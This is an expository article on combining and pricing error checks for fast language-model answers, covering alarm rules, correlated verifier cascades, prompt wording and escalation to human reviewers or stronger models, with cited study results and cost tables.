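In an invented example, two checks are run on 1,000 fast answers, of which 200 are wrong. Check A catches 60 errors and raises 16 false alarms. Check B catches 120 errors and raises 80 false alarms. The two checks catch 50 of the same errors but share no false alarms. A system that raises an alarm when either check does would therefore catch 60 + 120 − 50 = 130 errors, with 16 + 80 = 96 false alarms.

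### Pricing a missed error

Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed error cost *m*. Each option then has a total cost:

no check: 200m

Check A: 140m + 16

Check B: 80m + 80

either check: 70m + 96

If a missed error is *m* times as bad as a false alarm, check A is worth running when *m* is above 16/60, or about 0.27, because it catches 60 errors and raises 16 false alarms. Check B catches 60 more errors than A but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice when *m* is above about 1.07. Flagging an answer when either check flags it catches 10 more errors than B alone and raises 16 more false alarms, so it is better than B alone when *m* is above 1.6. When *m* is above about 10, the best policy is to flag every answer.

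The same reasoning sets the threshold of a graded check. Lowering the threshold adds alarms, which is worthwhile if the precision of the added alarms, not of all alarms together, is above 1/(1 + *m*). The two can differ considerably. When the alarms of checks A and B are pooled, 58% of them are true, but only 38% of those that A adds to B's are true.

These break-even points depend on how many of the answers are wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and A's two rates stayed the same, A would be worth running only when *m* is above about 1.3.

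### Acting only when both checks agree

A stricter rule raises an alarm only when both checks do. Here it catches 50 errors with no false alarms, for a loss of 150*m*. Compared with A alone, it misses 10 more errors but avoids 16 false alarms, so its loss is lower when *m* is below 1.6. With this rule available, A alone is never the best option. Requiring both alarms is best for *m* up to about 1.14, B alone is best from there to 1.6, and acting on either alarm is best above 1.6.

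| Alarm rule | Errors missed | False alarms | Cost at m = 0.5 | Cost at m = 1.3 | Cost at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 200 | 0 | 100 | 260 | 400 |
| Both A and B | 150 | 0 | 75 | 195 | 300 |
| A alone | 140 | 16 | 86 | 198 | 296 |
| B alone | 80 | 80 | 120 | 184 | 240 |
| Either A or B | 70 | 96 | 131 | 187 | 236 |

The "either" rule works best with checks that catch different errors, while the "both" rule works best with checks that catch the same errors but raise false alarms on different right answers. If A and B caught errors independently, they would share only 36 catches instead of 50. The "both" rule would then catch just those 36 errors, and the "either" rule would catch 144.

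Neither rule requires running both checks on every answer. Under the "both" rule, the system can run A first, then run B only on the 76 answers A flagged.

### Combining scores

Yes-or-no alarms discard the strength of each warning. A system can instead add up the checks' scores, with weights learned from answers marked right or wrong, so that a strong warning from one check can outweigh a weak one from the other. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, did this for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, combining measures such as semantic entropy with a probe of the model's internal states as it reads the question.

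The better signal depended on the model. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.81 for the probe. For Qwen3 4B, the probe did better, at 0.89 against 0.84. Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero, but the probe still gave them different scores. The rank correlation between the two signals was only 0.34 to 0.54, so combining them could help. Averaged over the four models, the combined score did better than entropy alone in most tests.

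The gain mattered most when the system was allowed very few errors. On biomedical questions, entropy alone could not bring the share of Ministral 8B's answers that were wrong down to 15% unless the system refused almost every question. Adding the probe lowered the error rate the system could reach without refusing that many. On the hardest set, open-ended medical questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet a chosen error rate. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the probe is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong.

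### Checks in series

A system with more than two checks can run them on each answer in sequence and return the answer only if every check accepts it. This extends the "either" rule, because any one alarm stops the answer.

If each check missed 30% of errors independently of the others, two checks together would miss 9% and five would miss about 0.24%. But some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose each check misses 10% of the easier half of errors and 50% of the harder half, which still averages 30%. Out of 100 errors, the first check misses 5 easier ones and 25 harder ones. Most of the errors left for the second check are therefore harder ones, and it misses 13 of the 30, or 43%. A third check would miss 48% of those 13.

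Han (2026) turns this into a general theory in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Let α be the chance that a check accepts a particular wrong answer. The share of errors that get past *k* checks is then the average of αᵏ over all the wrong answers. Unless α is the same for every error, each check removes a smaller fraction of the remaining errors than the one before. In the table's example, half of the original answers are wrong. Each check misses 30% of errors on average and never rejects a right answer, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

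| Checks in series | Accepted answers that are wrong, if checks were independent | Accepted answers that are wrong, with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The two columns start at the same value, so testing a single check does not reveal the problem. A team that tests one check and calculates the effect of ten from it would underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of about 3,000.

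A *blind spot*, meaning a set of errors that this kind of check never catches, is worse. Resampling, for example, never catches self-consistent errors. If half of the original answers are wrong and 10% of those errors are in the blind spot, about 9% of the accepted answers will still be wrong after any number of checks.

Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but a real experiment shows the same pattern. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took written explanations of moral judgments about pictured scenes, removed a necessary step from some, put a contradiction or an invented detail into others, and asked models to find the error. In one test, they asked five times about each explanation. A single call identified a missing step 28% of the time. Five independent calls would have identified 81% of the missing steps at least once, but the five real calls identified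 only 42%.

Real checks also reject some right answers, so a longer series can make the returned answers worse. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts on average 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right rises from 69% with one check to 79% with five, then falls to 62% with twenty. Some wrong answers pass almost every time, but hardly any right ones do, so a long series eventually removes right answers faster than wrong ones. Under the distributions that Han assumes, even the five checks that reach the 79% peak would reject about 82% of the right answers.

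### When to buy a different kind of check

To decide whether to add more checks of the same kind or a different kind, Han proposes running the existing check at least twice on each of the fast path's known errors. The earlier formula for error correlation then applies, where *b* is the share of these errors that one run misses and *j* is the share that both runs miss.

Suppose a check misses 60 of 200 errors on a single run and 31 on both of two runs. The correlation between the two runs' misses is about 0.3, and the second run catches 29 of the 60 errors that the first one missed. A weaker check of a different kind, which catches only 60% of all errors, would catch 36 of those 60 if it did equally well on them. It would then be the better second check, provided it didn't add too many false alarms.

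Han advises adding more checks of the same kind when the correlation is small, and otherwise changing the model family, the source of evidence or the tool. The test has to use the fast path's own errors. Han cites Tsui (2025), in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them.

### Changing the alarm level with a prompt

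When a model checks for errors, the wording of its instructions can also change the alarm level. Park and colleagues compared three sets of instructions for detecting errors they had put into the explanations. In the first set, they asked the model only whether the reasoning contained an error. In the second, they defined the three kinds of error, and in the third, they also told the model to look for a missing premise.

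| Instructions | False-alarm rate | Missing steps caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Three kinds of error defined | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Extra instruction about missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the errors was a real improvement. The model caught far more missing steps, 79% instead of 31%, and raised no more false alarms.

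The extra instruction caught more missing steps mostly by flagging more explanations overall. Keeping the second set of instructions and randomly flagging 37.5% of the explanations it leaves unflagged would also bring the false-alarm rate to 50%, and would catch about 87% of the missing steps, almost as many as the third set's 90%. The third set also caught fewer contradictions and invented details than the second, despite raising many more alarms. If 200 of 1,000 explanations had a missing step, switching from the second set to the third would catch 22 more of them and add 240 false alarms. By the cost rule, this is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

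This experiment tested the check on an explanation with a planted flaw, so the rates don't apply to fast answers. The better instructions also required knowing in advance what kind of error to look for.

### What to do after an alarm

The system can decline to answer, pass the question to a person, or return a slower answer. Declining removes the errors the check caught, but it withholds a right answer for every false alarm. A person may be able to correct the answer, but this takes longer.

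DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a threshold for passing a decision on. If a person's review costs *r* and an uncorrected error costs *w*, the system should ask for a review when the estimated chance that its answer is right is below

1 − r/w

If an error is four times as bad as having to do a review, the threshold is 75%. This corresponds to *m* = 3 in the earlier calculation, because catching an error still takes a review, which reduces the benefit from four to three. The rule depends on the estimated chance being accurate, and an overconfident model would act without review too often.

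The study also tested whether language models follow such a rule on their own. Eight models made predictions such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking. Each was told how accurate a simple predictor was in similar cases, then chose whether to act on its own prediction or pass it to a person. GPT-5-mini passed half of its predictions to a person when the stated accuracy was about 53%, whereas GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. A team that swaps one model for the other could therefore change its alarm level without noticing.

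Telling a model the costs of errors and reviews worked best when it also reasoned. With errors four times as costly as reviews, Qwen3.5-9B made the cheaper choice 62% of the time without cost information or reasoning, 64% with costs alone, 62% with reasoning alone and 79% with both. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 87%. These scores measure whether the models applied a threshold to an accuracy given in the prompt, not whether they could recognize their own errors. A team that has measured its check's rates can apply the threshold in ordinary code instead of relying on the model to do it.

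A person who reviews an answer may still miss its errors. Park and colleagues showed 800 people one explanation each and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People noticed 39% of the missing steps, 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, and they flagged 16% of the sound explanations. Confident wording lowered the share of flagged explanations from 47% to 41%. Reviewers may be harder to mislead if they work out the answer before seeing the model's explanation, but this experiment did not test that.

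### If the system reasons on every question anyway

Running a step-by-step check on every question seems to make the fast answer pointless. If the system returns the reasoned answer whenever the two differ, the user always receives the reasoned answer, so the system could have skipped the fast answer and the comparison. Each false alarm would also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The objection is correct for a system that only swaps one answer for the other, but a disagreement can still signal doubt. In the earlier example of a fast path and a check with mostly separate errors, the two gave the same answer to 708 of 1,000 questions, and 36 of those answers were wrong. The system could return these 708 answers with an error rate of about 5% and pass the other 292 questions to a person. The reasoned answer alone would not show which questions to pass on.

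A service that gives 100,000 fast answers a day could also run reasoning on only a random sample of 500 questions. If the fast and reasoned answers usually differ on 10% of questions and one day differ on 18%, the questions, the model or the check has probably changed, and someone should look into it. Such an audit takes little compute, but it doesn't correct the answers outside the sample.

A check can still be useful after the fast answer has been delivered, either because the user could not wait for the slow answer or because replacing a delivered answer has drawbacks of its own. A voice assistant may have to reply within a second, but it can correct itself shortly afterwards. A company that has stored a million fast classifications can recheck them overnight and use the alarms to find the records that need attention.

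### A cheap check that triggers reasoning

The fourth case uses a low-compute first check to select the questions that need more work. If this check takes a tenth as much compute as reasoning and raises an alarm on 20% of questions, the two together take 30% as much compute as reasoning on every question, plus the compute for the fast answers. The errors that the first check misses remain.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Derailer-Rerailer*, tested this arrangement with a few samples as the first check. The system kept the samples' answer if they agreed and otherwise used a method that needed more computation. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, taking a majority vote over many samples for every question gave 79.8% accuracy with about 1,730 tokens, while voting only after a disagreement gave 79.7% with about 760. On two other models, the system also used less than half the tokens and lost at most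 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. These models are now old, and even the first samples contained written reasoning, so the savings could differ for a newer model that answers without it.

Checking fewer answers sometimes improved accuracy. Wan and colleagues' method of comparing solutions step by step scored 80.0% when Claude used it on every question and 82.1% when used only after a disagreement. This suggests that the method turned some stable right answers into wrong ones. However, checking only after a disagreement misses self-consistent errors, because they never trigger the second stage. In Khan and T's test, the system was more accurate when it skipped the extra pass and used the model's own entropy, which was already available, to decide which questions to send to a larger model.

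### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger model

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested escalation with a current large model. JEV is a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. It judged which of two responses was better, with each pair presented in both orders. The system kept verdicts with an average probability of at least 0.9 and passed the rest to GPT-6, which costs about 277 times as much per judgment. Li and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance using 96 other pairs. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their figures.

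| | RewardBench (mostly ordinary preferences) | JudgeBench (difficult correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs passed to GPT-6 | 25% | 65% |
| Catch rate for JEV's errors | 82% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 59% |
| Accuracy of JEV alone | 92.8% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy of the combined system | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of GPT-6 alone | 92.4% | 93.0% |
| Fee compared with GPT-6 alone | 27% | 67% |

On both sets, about three in four alarms were false. This was acceptable because a false alarm led to only one more call, and GPT-6 usually confirmed the right verdict. The same precision would be much harder to accept if each alarm took ten minutes of a specialist's time.

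A threshold that works on one kind of question may fail on another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger model, the same selection rule chose a threshold of 0.7, which scored 4.8 percentage points lower on JudgeBench than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from JudgeBench. Li and colleagues then tried a more cautious rule, which accepts a threshold only if the loss stays within two points even at the lower end of a confidence interval. With about 100 labelled pairs, this reduced the risk of a larger loss from about 45% to about 5%. In a live test on two new sets of questions, the cautious rule matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it sent 74% of the pairs to the stronger model and saved only a quarter of the fee.

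Escalation cannot fix errors that both models make. When JEV judged each JudgeBench pair once, GPT-6 repeated 15 of JEV's 75 errors. JEV's confidence was also less informative when the worse response was the more elaborate one. Its AUROC was then 0.76, compared with 0.84 when both responses had the same style. When the task was to judge whether free-form responses contained false statements without reference text, the AUROC was 0.50, so no threshold would have helped.
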